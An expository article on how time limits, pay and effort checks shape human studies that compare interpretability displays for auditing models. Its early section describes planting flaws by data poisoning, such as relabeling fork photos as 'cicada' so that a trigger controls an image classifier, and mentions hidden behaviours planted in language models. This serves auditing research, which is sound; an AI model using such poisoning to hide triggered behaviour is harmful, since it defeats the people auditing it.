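# Time limits, pay and effort in studies of people auditing models with interpretability tools

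## How display formats are tested on human auditors

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. Researchers can present the findings in different display formats, such as a sentence describing what one part of a network responds to, a sheet of example images, or a program with menus and a search box. An auditor is a person, team or AI agent that uses such a display to find out what is wrong with a model. To compare formats on human auditors, researchers show several groups the same model, give each group a different display, and count how often each group finds the fault. The count also depends on how much time the auditors have, how much they are paid and how hard they try.

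### Planting a flaw

Researchers can't mark auditors' answers about an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of its faults. They therefore train a fault into a model on purpose, so that they know the right answer in advance. Such a fault is called a planted mechanism, a term that covers flaws, triggers and hidden behaviours.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve flaws in an image classifier. One causes the network to label pictures that contain a fork as cicadas. The researchers used a detector to find training photographs that happened to contain a fork, relabeled some of these "cicada" (about 1 in every 1,500 training images), and trained the network on the altered set for two more passes. On images held back from training, the fork trigger worked 30.8% of the time, and a smiley-face sticker meant to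 produce the label "bullfrog" worked 95.8% of the time. With all twelve flaws in place, the network's accuracy on clean images had dropped by only 2.9 percentage points, so a routine accuracy test would have given little hint of them.

Casper and colleagues warn that planting flaws tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which may make planted flaws easier to find than real ones. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), scores on hidden behaviours planted in language models can vary significantly with how the model was trained, and it is unclear whether a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours would also help them find ones that arise naturally.

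### One study from start to finish

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues generated pictures of two abstract animals built from blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy. The defining difference between the two is the position of their legs. The researchers biased the training pictures so that when the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. When it was clear, Peekies tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies rounder ones.

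A network may not use a bias in its training data, so the researchers changed one attribute of a picture at a time and recorded how often the network's answer flipped. It flipped 41.7% of the time for the legs, 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background, which had no connection with either animal. The rates for shape and background were close, but changes of shape tended to push the output in a consistent direction, while changes of background pushed it at random. The answer key therefore counted legs, colour and shape as attributes that matter to this network, and background and posture as ones that don't.

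The researchers then tested three displays, each with 50 images. One was a plain grid of pictures sorted by how confidently the network assigned them to either animal. Another showed counterfactuals, rows in which a picture changes in small steps until the network's answer flips. The last showed "concepts", groups of pictures in which an algorithm had highlighted the regions that share some internal pattern. The researchers assigned 240 people to the displays at random, 80 to each, so that the groups would be alike, on average, in skill and patience.

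After some tutorial videos each participant judged five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network and wrote a short justification. The score was the percentage of correct judgements, and guessing would earn 50%. These are the averages for the 192 people whose answers passed the researchers' quality checks:

| Display | All five attributes | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
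| Sorted grid | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Subtracting one row from another gives the format effect, which is the difference in auditors' scores between two display formats, other things being equal. The effect is about 49 points between the grid and the concepts. It is 3.7 points between the counterfactuals and the grid, which Sixt and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Although this overall difference is small, people with counterfactuals did 23 points better on colour than people with the grid, and 17 points worse on background. They did worse on background partly because the background in the counterfactual pictures shifted very slightly and some participants took the shift for a clue. A different set of questions could have reversed the order of these two displays.

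### Compact, dense and exploratory formats

Displays differ in how much effort they take to read. Suppose, for example, that a team builds three displays to help auditors find the fork flaw. The flaw comes from Casper, but the displays are hypothetical.

A compact format gives a short finding, in this case the single line "Pictures containing forks raise the score for 'cicada'." An auditor reads it in a few seconds. If the line is wrong, or if the software that produced it wrote "tableware" instead of "forks", the auditor has almost nothing to check it against.

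A dense format shows the auditor a lot of evidence at once and takes a long time to read. For example, a team might print eighty photographs that the network labelled as cicadas, each with a confidence score and a heat map of the regions that most influenced the label. Forks might appear in perhaps twenty of them, next to plates, hands and salad. The auditor would have to notice that the forks recur and then rule out the plates as the cause of the label. Sixt and colleagues call their sorted grid "visually dense", and they chose 50 images because pilot studies had shown that participants' attention was limited.

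An exploratory format is an interactive tool in which the auditor chooses what to look at and must first learn how the tool works. Our auditor might list every cicada prediction, sort by confidence, open one of the network's internal features, paint the fork out of a picture and run the network on it again. This can settle the question about the plates, which neither of the other displays can do with certainty, but the auditor has to think of testing the fork because there is no mention of forks on the opening screen.

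Learning such a tool takes a good part of a session. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers tested a program for browsing the features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate parts. They met each participant on a two-hour video call. After a presentation, a tutorial and practice questions on an example model, participants had 30 minutes to explore a classifier of news articles.

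### Time, pay and effort

The experimenter sets the time budget, the pay and the effort required. The time budget, which is the total time an auditor may spend, can lower scores by stopping people before they get through the display. A bonus for each correct answer gives auditors more reason to be careful than a flat sum, which they earn just by finishing. Comprehension tests and minimum answering times, used to demand or check effort, change both how people work and whose answers stay in the data.

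Papers tend to cover time limits, pay and effort checks in a line or two in the description of the participants. Sixt and colleagues paid an average of £11.45 an hour, including £0.40 for each correct answer. They excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test twice or who gave the answers about the attributes in under 30 seconds. The body of the paper mentions a time limit, but only the study plan at the back gives its length, 77 minutes. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), a study of explanations for text classifiers, paid participants $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess about the model's prediction and 20 cents each time their edits to a text flipped the prediction. A recruitment test screened out people who guessed within five seconds, too quickly to have read the review.

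### Accuracy, time taken and preference

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the planted mechanism. It should be compared with the score expected from guessing, which is 50% on a relevant-or-irrelevant question and 12.5% on the eight-option questions that Casper and colleagues gave online participants.

The time auditors take is a result that the study measures, whereas the time budget is a condition that the researchers set. Time taken is hard to interpret without accuracy, because an auditor who finishes early may have had a clear display or may have given up.

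Studies also ask users which display they prefer, how useful they found it, and whether they trust the model. These answers may not reflect how accurate the users are. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), 200 people saw explanations of a dog-breed classifier and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend it for deployment. When Sixt and colleagues tried a deployment question in their pilot studies, participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A deployment rating therefore depends on both whether the person found the flaw and whether they mind it, so a high rating may not mean they missed it. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) separated the two by giving participants questionnaires on trust, fairness and usefulness, and searching their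 written comments for signs that they had noticed the model discriminating by race or gender.

### Crowdwork platforms

Many of the people in these studies come from crowdwork platforms, websites where anyone can post a task with a price for registered workers to take up. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk, launched in 2005 and at one point had more than 500,000 workers, who were generally paid a few cents per task, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). It shut down on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Sixt and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers.

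On Prolific, the researcher estimates how long a study will take and sets a fixed reward, which the site converts to an hourly rate. Prolific's *Estimated vs average reward per hour* gives the example of a £3 reward for an estimated 20 minutes, shown as £9 an hour. The rate must be at least £6 or $8 an hour before bonuses, and every participant gets the same base reward however long they take. In that £3 study, someone who finishes in ten minutes earns £18 an hour, while someone who reads everything twice and takes forty minutes earns £4.50 an hour. If participants take so long on average that their pay falls below the minimum, the researcher has to top it up, but this depends on the average and doesn't specifically compensate one careful reader.

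Prolific also sets a maximum time automatically, based on the researcher's estimate. Workers see both the estimate and the maximum before they start, and researchers typically do not pay for a submission that has timed out, according to Prolific's *Why does my submission show as timed out*.

Long sessions are expensive for the researcher. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee for academic users of a third of all rewards, so ten extra minutes for 240 people at £9 an hour would cost £480, including the fee. Most studies on Prolific are short. In *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (2023), staff of Prolific and of Gorilla, a company that hosts online experiments, examined 152,127 studies posted on Prolific in 2022 and found that the median study took 8.43 minutes.

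Some workers depend on Mechanical Turk for their living. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes relying on the site as a full-time job after an illness forced her to work from home. Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues put median earnings on the site at $2.00 an hour, although the average requester paid $11.00, and suggest that part of the gap may arise because fair tasks are hard to find. Workers who depend on this income have good reason to finish each task quickly and start another.

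People who audit models for a living usually work under different conditions from study participants. They earn a salary or a fee for the whole job, so they lose little or no pay by spending another hour with a display. Spending a morning learning an awkward tool can be worthwhile because they will use it again. They can also ask a colleague or come back the next day, and they will probably hear about it if they miss a serious flaw.

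### Format or session

Write S_A(t, p, e) for the average score under format A when auditors have time t, pay p and put in effort e, and S_B(t, p, e) for the same under format B. The format effect is then

Δ(t, p, e) = S_A(t, p, e) − S_B(t, p, e).

An experiment that fixes one time limit, one rate of pay and one set of checks measures Δ only under those conditions. Random assignment makes the people in the two groups comparable, but the same time limit can still affect the two displays differently. Ten minutes may be ample for a one-line summary and barely enough to open an interactive tool. If Δ keeps its sign and roughly its size as the conditions change, it is reasonable to attribute it to the format. If A does better in ten minutes and B does better over two days, as can happen when accuracy rises at different speeds under the two, then which format does better depends on the time limit.

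The 49-point gap that Sixt and colleagues found between the grid and the concepts seems to come from the formats themselves. People who saw the concepts often expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, which it did not do, and another hour probably would not have corrected that expectation. The cause of the 23-point gap on colour is less certain. The grid showed the colour clue only as a tendency, and most of the participants who expected every picture to fit the rule missed it. Some of them might have found it with more time or a larger bonus, but everyone in the study had the same time limit and pay scheme, so the data cannot show whether either would have helped.

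## Why the best format can depend on the time allowed

People usually make fewer mistakes when they take longer, a relation psychologists call the speed-accuracy tradeoff. In a review titled *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, Heitz (2014) traces the first evidence for it in people's choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. Because of this tradeoff, the display format that leads to more accurate answers under a short time limit can lead to less accurate answers than another format under a longer one.

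### How accuracy grows with time

In a 1958 experiment that Heitz describes, Becker showed people a series of cards, each printed with a letter, and asked which of two decks the cards came from. One deck might hold twice as many Ps as Qs, and the other equal numbers. People could look at as many cards as they needed. A chance run of Ps can easily mislead someone who stops after three cards, but is much less likely to mislead someone who stops after thirty. An auditor looking through "cicada" predictions for a common object is in a similar position, since fifteen pictures with a fork in them are stronger evidence than one. Most current models of decision-making explain the tradeoff between speed and accuracy by assuming that people collect evidence until they have enough to satisfy themselves, and settle for less when they are in a hurry.

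Researchers have to control when people answer to trace how accuracy grows with time. One method is to give a signal at an unpredictable moment and require an immediate answer. Franck and Wagers (2020) used this method in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* to study memory for the nouns in nonsense sentences. In tasks of this kind, the signal comes between about 0.1 and 3 seconds after the test word appears. People do no better than chance with the earliest signals. Their accuracy rises with later signals, then levels off.

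The standard curve for this pattern is

P(t) = a(1 − exp(−(t − d)/T)) for t > d,

with P(t) = 0 before that. Psychologists call it an exponential approach to a limit, and Heitz cites a 1977 paper by Wayne Wickelgren among those that use it. For an audit, let P(t) be the share of auditors who can name the planted mechanism after t minutes, leaving out lucky guesses. Then d is the time before the display yields anything, which includes learning how to work it. T sets the pace of progress after that: the share reaches 63% of its ceiling at T minutes past d, 86% at 2T and 95% at 3T. The ceiling itself is a, the share who would find the mechanism if they had all the time they wanted. It can be well below 1, because some displays leave out what the auditor needs.

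On multiple-choice questions, auditors also get credit for lucky guesses. If guessing earns a score of c, the expected score is c + (1 − c)P(t). On a relevant-or-irrelevant question, where c is 50%, a 40-point difference in how often auditors know the answer becomes a 20-point difference in their expected scores.

Two groups can perform equally well at very short and very long time limits but differ in between. In 2007, Heitz and Engle asked people with high and low working memory to name the middle letter in a row of distracting ones, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were near chance with very little time and appeared to do equally well with enough time, but in between the high-memory group improved faster. Researchers who had used only the longest deadline would have seen no difference between the groups. Most comparisons of display formats report only an average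 at a single setting, which Heitz calls a "snapshot" of performance.

### An imaginary comparison of two formats

Suppose researchers plant the fork flaw in an image classifier and compare a compact summary with an exploratory tool. All the numbers in this example are imaginary. The summary takes a minute to find and read, and people who are going to get the answer from it do so quickly (d = 1, T = 3). But the line is vague, and half the auditors never get from "tableware" to forks (a = 0.50). The tool takes ten minutes to learn and progress after that is slow (d = 10, T = 30), but 85% of auditors would find the flaw eventually (a = 0.85). The curve then gives these scores:

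| Time allowed | Compact summary | Exploratory tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.475 | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 60 minutes | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Suppose three teams run this study with the same auditors, model and displays but different time limits. The team that stops at 10 minutes finds that nearly half the people with the summary named the flaw and nobody with the tool did. It reports that the tool is useless to auditors, and perhaps that users found it confusing. The team that stops at 30 minutes finds the summary ahead by 9 points. A gap of that size could easily be chance with 80 auditors per format, the number Sixt and colleagues used, so this team reports no detectable difference. The team that allows an hour finds the tool ahead by 19 points, enough to stand out from chance with the same number of auditors, and recommends it. The teams reach different conclusions even though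 none of them has made an error.

The summary's score reaches its ceiling of 0.50 long before the curves cross, so they cross when the tool's score reaches 0.50. Solving 0.85(1 − exp(−(t − 10)/30)) = 0.50 gives t = 10 + 30 × 0.887, or about 37 minutes.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the researchers teach people the tool before the clock starts, so that d falls to zero, the crossing comes at about 27 minutes. If the tool's ceiling is only 0.55, the crossing comes at 82 minutes, and most online studies would end well before then. If the ceiling is below 0.50, the tool never catches up.

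In general, a format with a higher ceiling eventually comes out ahead, however late it starts. A format that starts later, improves more slowly and has a lower ceiling is behind at every time limit, so a short study ranks it correctly. If two formats differ only in d, the one that starts later is always behind, but the gap shrinks over time. A short study would rank them correctly but greatly exaggerate how much the choice matters to someone with a whole afternoon.

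### When auditors choose when to stop

All three teams stopped everyone at the same moment. In many other studies, people hand in their answers when they like, within a generous time limit. For example, few participants probably reached the 77-minute limit in Sixt and colleagues' study plan.

Under a strict deadline, people using a harder display finish less of the work, so they give more wrong answers or none at all. People who can choose when to stop may keep going until they feel about as sure as they would with an easier display. They then take longer, but their accuracy may look normal. Suppose that in the imaginary study, auditors work until 40% of those using each format have the answer. That takes 5.8 minutes with the summary and 29 minutes with the tool. A paper that reported only accuracy would show the formats as equal, even though the tool took five times as long.

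Knight and Kantowitz (1974), in *Speed-accuracy tradeoff in double stimulation*, found that the same difficulty could mainly slow people down or mainly cause errors, depending on how they were paid. Participants responded to two signals in quick succession, and the task became harder as the gap between the signals shrank. When pay favoured accuracy, people responded to the first signal more slowly as the gap shrank but stayed about as accurate. When pay favoured speed, they slowed only slightly and made more errors. Someone who looked only at errors would have concluded that short gaps did harm when pay favoured speed and hardly any when it favoured accuracy.

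Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) found in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* that almost every kind of added complexity made people slower to check an explanation. An accuracy score alone might not show this slowdown.

Auditors can't see their own chance of being right. They stop when they feel sure or when the pay no longer seems worth the effort. A clear, confident but wrong summary might satisfy them within a minute. In that case, letting auditors choose when to stop doesn't equalise accuracy across formats, and those who use the summary finish quickly with wrong answers.

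Plotting each person's accuracy against the time they took in a free-stopping study doesn't generally recover the curve. Heitz simulated an experiment with three deadlines and set accuracy at 50%, 70% and 90%, so that more time helped. Yet among the answers given under any one deadline, the slower ones could be more accurate, less accurate or no different, depending on how he had set the speed of errors relative to correct answers. In an audit, people who are stuck take longer, so the slowest may well do worst even if the extra time didn't harm them.

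When people choose when to stop, psychologists can separate skill from caution by fitting a model of evidence-gathering to each person's answers and response times. This gives separate estimates of how fast the person takes in evidence and how much they need before deciding. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy* (Stafford, 2020) showed in simulations that this method can detect differences between groups with far fewer participants than accuracy or time alone. But each simulated participant made 40 decisions, at about a second each. An auditor who spends an hour on one planted mechanism provides only one answer and one time, which isn't enough to estimate both traits.

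### Scoring speed and accuracy together

Since a hard format can make people either slower or less accurate, it seems natural to combine time and accuracy in one score. Researchers have several ways of doing so, and with the hypothetical numbers, which format scores better depends on the method used.

The simplest rule is to compare accuracy at a deadline, which puts the tool ahead at 60 minutes. Another is to compare the number of correct answers per hour. Psychologists call this the rate correct score, and *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* defines it as the proportion correct divided by the average time taken. When both groups get the same time, the score divides both accuracies by the same number, so their order doesn't change.

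Which format is better can change when auditors are free to stop and move on to another model. An auditor with the summary gets the most correct answers per hour, 4.9, by stopping after about 3 minutes, even though only 26% of the answers will be right. With the tool, the best stopping time is about 32 minutes, which gives 44% right and 0.83 correct answers per hour.

The best stopping time also depends on how quickly the next task arrives. If auditors with the summary had to wait half an hour between models, they would do best by spending nearly 9 minutes on each, and would get 46% right. Heitz reports that people in laboratory tasks answer more carefully when the next question is slow to come, although not everyone does.

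Average time to discovery depends on the length of the session, although it is an attractive measure for audits because it seems to need no arbitrary cut-off. In a one-hour session, the people who find the flaw take 4 minutes on average with the summary and 28 minutes with the tool. These averages leave out everyone who found nothing, including half the summary's users. In a 30-minute session, the tool's average would be 19 minutes, because the slower discoveries would not have happened. Counting each person who fails as having taken the whole session gives one-hour averages of 32 minutes for the summary and 38 for the tool. By that measure, the tool has the lower average only in sessions longer than about 86 minutes.

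Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed measuring the rate at which people gain information. Their formula for this information transfer rate is

ITR = I(Y_H, Y_ML) / t,

where Y_H stands for the people's answers, Y_ML for the model's predictions, and t for the average time per answer in seconds. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the answers reveal about the predictions:

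I(Y_H, Y_ML) = Σ p(y_ML, y_H) log₂ [p(y_ML, y_H) / (p(y_ML) p(y_H))].

The sum runs over every possible pair of prediction and answer. If the answers are independent of the predictions, every logarithm is zero, so I is zero. If there are two equally common labels and people always match the model, I is 1 bit.

Schmidt and Biessmann tried this on Mechanical Turk with two tasks, sorting books into nine categories and judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. Some workers saw plain text, and others saw it with three words highlighted. The words were chosen either by LIME, a popular method that deletes random words and records how the model's prediction changes, or by a simpler calculation called COVAR. The workers never saw the model's predictions. On the film reviews, accuracy rose from 78.0% with plain text to 84.5% with COVAR, while the average time fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds.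 The information rate was 0.020 bits per second with plain text, 0.045 with LIME and 0.072 with COVAR. Since COVAR improved both speed and accuracy, any sensible rule for combining them would have ranked it first. The choice of rule matters when one format is faster and the other more accurate, which did not happen in this experiment.

The film review results also show a problem with using the measure for audits. With COVAR, workers' answers carried more information about the model's predictions (0.072 bits per second) than about the true labels (0.060). Schmidt and Biessmann interpret a ratio of the first rate to the second above 1 as a sign that people trust the model too much. The time t cancels out of this ratio because both rates are divided by it, although they write that the ratio captures how long people spend deciding. An auditor who agrees with a faulty model has missed the fault,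 so a study of audits should compare the answers with the planted mechanism by substituting it for Y_ML in the formula.

To apply the adapted formula to the imaginary study, we also have to assume that there are eight equally likely flaws and that each auditor either names the right one or admits to not knowing, with the same chance of failure whichever flaw it is. A correct answer then provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the rate is 3P(t)/t, which ranks the formats in the same order as correct answers per hour. If auditors who don't know guess at random instead, their answers carry much less information, even though a higher percentage are correct. When P is 0.50, the answers carry 1.5 bits per auditor without guessing and about 0.8 with it.

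| Scoring rule, one-hour session | Compact summary | Exploratory tool | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who found the flaw by the deadline | 50% | 69% | Tool |
| Correct answers per hour, each format at its best stopping time | 4.9 | 0.83 | Summary |
| Average time to discovery, finders only | 4 min | 28 min | Summary |
| Average time to discovery, failures counted as 60 min | 32 min | 38 min | Summary |
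| Bits per minute, everyone answering at 60 min | 0.025 | 0.034 | Tool |
| Bits per minute, each format at its best stopping time | 0.24 | 0.041 | Summary |

The right rule depends on the job. Someone screening several hundred small models, with another check to follow, may reasonably want the most correct answers per hour. For a team with a week to examine one important model, accuracy at a realistic deadline is the better rule. The team gains nothing from answering quickly if it is wrong three times in four, and it can't make up for a wrong answer on the next model.

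Scores that divide accuracy by time are also flawed because they change even when the display stays the same. People who spend 60 minutes with the summary instead of 30 are just as accurate but score half as much. Stafford objects that such ratios treat the relation between time and accuracy as a straight line when it is a curve, so they mislead most near chance and near the ceiling. They may also mainly reflect either time or accuracy. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures* examined a score that divides time by accuracy, in tests of people's sense of number, and found that it tracked time much more closely than accuracy.

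Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, recommend the balanced integration score, which scales time and accuracy by how much each varies and then subtracts one from the other. This gives the two equal weight, and in their simulations it corrected for differences in caution between groups. But an auditing team may care more about one than the other. Publishing accuracy and time separately for each format lets readers choose their own weights.

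### How well the curve fits an audit

Psychologists established the curve on tasks that last seconds, and an hour is 1,200 times as long as the longest signal delay in the memory experiments. Over an hour, people get tired, change their approach and take notes. They also talk themselves out of correct answers, but the formula doesn't allow accuracy to fall with time.

Research on slower, more open-ended work gives some support for the same shape. *Use or Consequences*, a study of creative thinking, asked people for unusual uses of a brick or for the consequences of a change in gravity. It fitted the running total of their ideas with a(1 − exp(−λt)), the same curve without the initial delay, so ideas come quickly at first and then taper off. But the total includes both good and bad ideas, and an auditor can have many ideas about a model without any of them identifying the planted flaw.

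Even in short tasks, the exact formula isn't settled. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* fitted both an exponential curve and a hyperbola, which approaches its ceiling more slowly. If both curves in the imaginary study are replaced with hyperbolas that have the same ceilings and reach half of them at the same times, the tool's score at 60 minutes falls from 0.69 to 0.60. The crossing barely moves, from 37 minutes to 36. The claim that the better format can depend on the time allowed therefore doesn't rely on this particular formula.

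The group's curve is also compatible with sudden insight, where an auditor may stare at cicadas for forty minutes without any partial progress, then notice a fork and have the whole answer at once. If each auditor who is able to find the flaw has the same chance of noticing it in every minute after the first ten, about 3.3%, the share who have found it follows the tool's curve exactly. Psychologists long argued over whether ordinary decisions are gradual or all-or-nothing, because averages can look smooth either way. Meyer and Irwin, in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, describe a more elaborate procedure for telling them apart, in which a signal to answer at once interrupts people on only some trials. The distinction matters less for ranking formats than for theories of the mind, but it affects the value of an interrupted audit. At 30 minutes, auditors who progress gradually can hand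 over a useful list of suspects, while those waiting for an insight have nothing.

The exponential curve fits less well when an investigation needs several steps in a row. To pin down the fork flaw with the tool, an auditor has to list the cicada predictions, notice the forks, and then paint one out. Hardly anyone will finish all three steps soon after learning the tool, so the share who succeed should rise slowly at first, then faster, then level off. The exponential curve, by contrast, is steepest at the start. A short study would then underrate the tool even more than the example suggests.

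People also behave differently when they know how long they have. Someone with only ten minutes may skip the tutorial, click on the first thing that looks odd, and occasionally get lucky, so the true score at ten minutes might not be zero. Heitz describes an experiment in which Dambacher and Hübner tested the same people with known deadlines and with unpredictable signals to respond. The curves agreed surprisingly well, though accuracy was lower overall with signals. Those choices took a fraction of a second, which leaves little time to plan. Auditors with an hour can plan much more, so their interim answers at 10 and 30 minutes may not score the same as answers from separate 10-minute and 30-minute studies.

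To test the model, researchers would randomly assign fresh auditors to each combination of format and time limit. Heitz puts the minimum at three deadlines, but a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any three rising points, so testing its shape requires more. Studies in psychology often use five to eight. Scores that fell at the longer limits, or stayed flat for half an hour and then rose sharply, would refute the exponential curve, although the ranking of the formats might still reverse with more time. If one format scored higher than another at every limit, from the shortest to the longest that working auditors would ever have, that would refute the crossing for that pair, and a ten-minute study would have picked the right format.

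## Experiments on answering time, time pressure and open-ended exploration

The curves for the summary and the tool were imaginary, but experiments on related tasks show how real people trade time against accuracy when they work with explanations, advice and interactive displays. Participants checked recommendations against rules, solved puzzles with help from an AI, explored gene data, or answered questions about a language model's internals. None of them searched a model for a planted mechanism, so any conclusion about audits is an extrapolation from a different task.

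### Longer explanations and slower answers

Narayanan and colleagues gave workers on Mechanical Turk puzzles about aliens, so that prior knowledge of food or medicine wouldn't affect their answers. Each puzzle came with a list of rules, which the researchers had written by hand but presented as the reasoning of a machine learning system. One rule might state that an alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another that a sad alien wants spices, or vegetables with candy. The worker read the rules, the alien's circumstances and a recommended meal, then judged whether the meal fitted the rules, which it did half the time. A second version used symptoms and drugs instead of circumstances and meals.

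The researchers lengthened some lists to as many as ten lines and had some rules recommend more items. They also added new concepts, such as "windy" for an alien that is checking the news or coughing. They either gave each concept a name and its own line or spelled it out inside the rules that used it. In another experiment, they repeated the same conditions in more of the lines. They recruited 600 people and analyzed the results of the 452 who passed the practice questions.

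Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran a larger version with 900 people, of whom 367 stayed in the analysis. They added one task in which workers chose a suitable meal themselves, and another in which workers said whether changing one of the alien's circumstances would change whether the meal suited it. Both teams told workers to put accuracy first and speed second, and neither set a time limit in the main experiments. Neither paper gives the amount of pay.

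The table shows how many seconds each change added to an answer, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
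| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Going from two lines to ten added about 30 seconds in the 2018 food experiment and about 8 in the 2019 one. New concepts added a lot of time in both studies, while repeating conditions had a small effect that was indistinguishable from zero in 2019. The result in the last row surprised the researchers, who had expected named concepts to save time. One possible reason is that readers have to find both the concept's definition and the rule that uses it, instead of a single long line. Adding a glossary to make a display clearer may therefore slow readers down.

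Accuracy changed much less. In the 2018 study, only two of the ten trends in accuracy remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both were in the medicine version, where people made more mistakes as the list grew longer but fewer as the number of new concepts rose. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a detectable effect on accuracy, although the questions about changed circumstances were harder than the others.

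Workers in the 2019 study also disliked the slower explanations, and their difficulty ratings largely followed their answering times. Lage and colleagues point out that this may be partly because workers who finished faster earned more per hour. The ratings therefore can't be used to tell whether workers found long explanations confusing or just unprofitable.

### What a deadline might do to the same explanations

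Lage and colleagues expected that a time limit would turn these differences in speed into differences in accuracy. The only direct evidence comes from pilot studies that both papers describe. When the researchers asked people to answer quickly or within a time limit, accuracy was much lower. As time ran out, people preferred to give an answer rather than leave the question blank. The pilots suggest that deadlines cause errors in general. But the papers don't report whether deadlines cause more errors with long explanations than with short ones, so it is an inference that a time limit would change how the formats compare on accuracy.

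The effect could be large. Suppose a short explanation takes 25 seconds to read on average, a long one takes 55, and the time limit is 40 seconds. Say 90% of people finish the short explanation in time and 25% finish the long one. If those who finish are right 90% of the time and the rest guess between yes and no, accuracy is 86% with the short explanation and 60% with the long one. Without the limit, accuracy would be 90% with either explanation. The 30-second difference matches the 2018 food experiment, but the other numbers are made up.

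The example also assumes that people read at the same pace with or without a limit. In practice, they might have time to spare and lose little by hurrying, or they might take a shortcut, such as accepting an answer someone else has suggested.

### AI advice with a clock on the screen

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) adapted the alien puzzles to study how people use AI advice when they feel hurried. Participants on Prolific played doctors who had to choose one medicine for each alien, using its symptoms and a list of treatment rules. An alien could have two correct medicines. The better one, which accounted for more of the symptoms, earned 1 point, and the other earned 0.5. A wrong medicine earned nothing.

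One group of participants had no AI help. A second group saw an AI recommendation with a one-line reason as soon as the puzzle appeared. A third group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A fourth group got one of these three arrangements at random on each question. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a person who copied every recommendation would score 70%. Overreliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Swaroop and colleagues measured it as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

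The time pressure came from two clocks. One counted down to the end of the session. The other counted down from a suggested 60 seconds for each alien. It turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers, but people could overrun it without penalty.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. When advice came first, people took 48 seconds per puzzle without the clocks and 39 with them. Overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

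These averages don't show the effect of block order. People who began without clocks behaved differently in their later block without clocks. By then they had worked under time pressure, and they kept up the faster pace. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and keep doing so, even if it makes them less accurate.

Practice is unlikely to explain all of the speed, though it might explain some, since people usually get quicker at puzzles. In the researchers' second experiment, people who never saw a clock also worked for 20 minutes, so they had as much time to practise, yet they averaged 76 seconds per puzzle when advice came first. An auditor who takes a ten-minute test before an hour-long one may also hurry through the second, which is a reason to give the two tests to separate groups.

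The second experiment gave 316 people a single block of 20 minutes, either with clocks throughout or without any. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for people without clocks and the figure after it is for people with them:

| Help from the AI | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
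| Advice after own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Swaroop and colleagues detected no differences in score, speed or overreliance between the three kinds of help when people had no time pressure. Under time pressure, people who got advice first were faster than the other assisted groups and overrelied on the advice more often, but their scores were about the same.

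Whether this makes advice-first the better format depends on the scoring rule. Judging by the averages, people without clocks would earn about 12 points in 20 minutes with either order of advice, while people with clocks would earn about 22 points when advice came first and 17 when it came second. If only the score per puzzle counted, the two orders would tie in both cases.

The experiment tested the same formats with and without time pressure, which makes it unusually relevant to whether time changes a format's effect, but its evidence on this is weak. People who got advice first were 3 seconds faster than people who got it second without clocks, and 14 seconds faster with them. The published standard errors imply that this 11-second change has a standard error of about 9 seconds, so it could easily be chance. So could the change in the overreliance gap, which widened by 10 points, from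 5 to 15, with a standard error of about 8.5 points. There is stronger evidence that clocks increased overreliance on advice shown first, from 41% to 59%.

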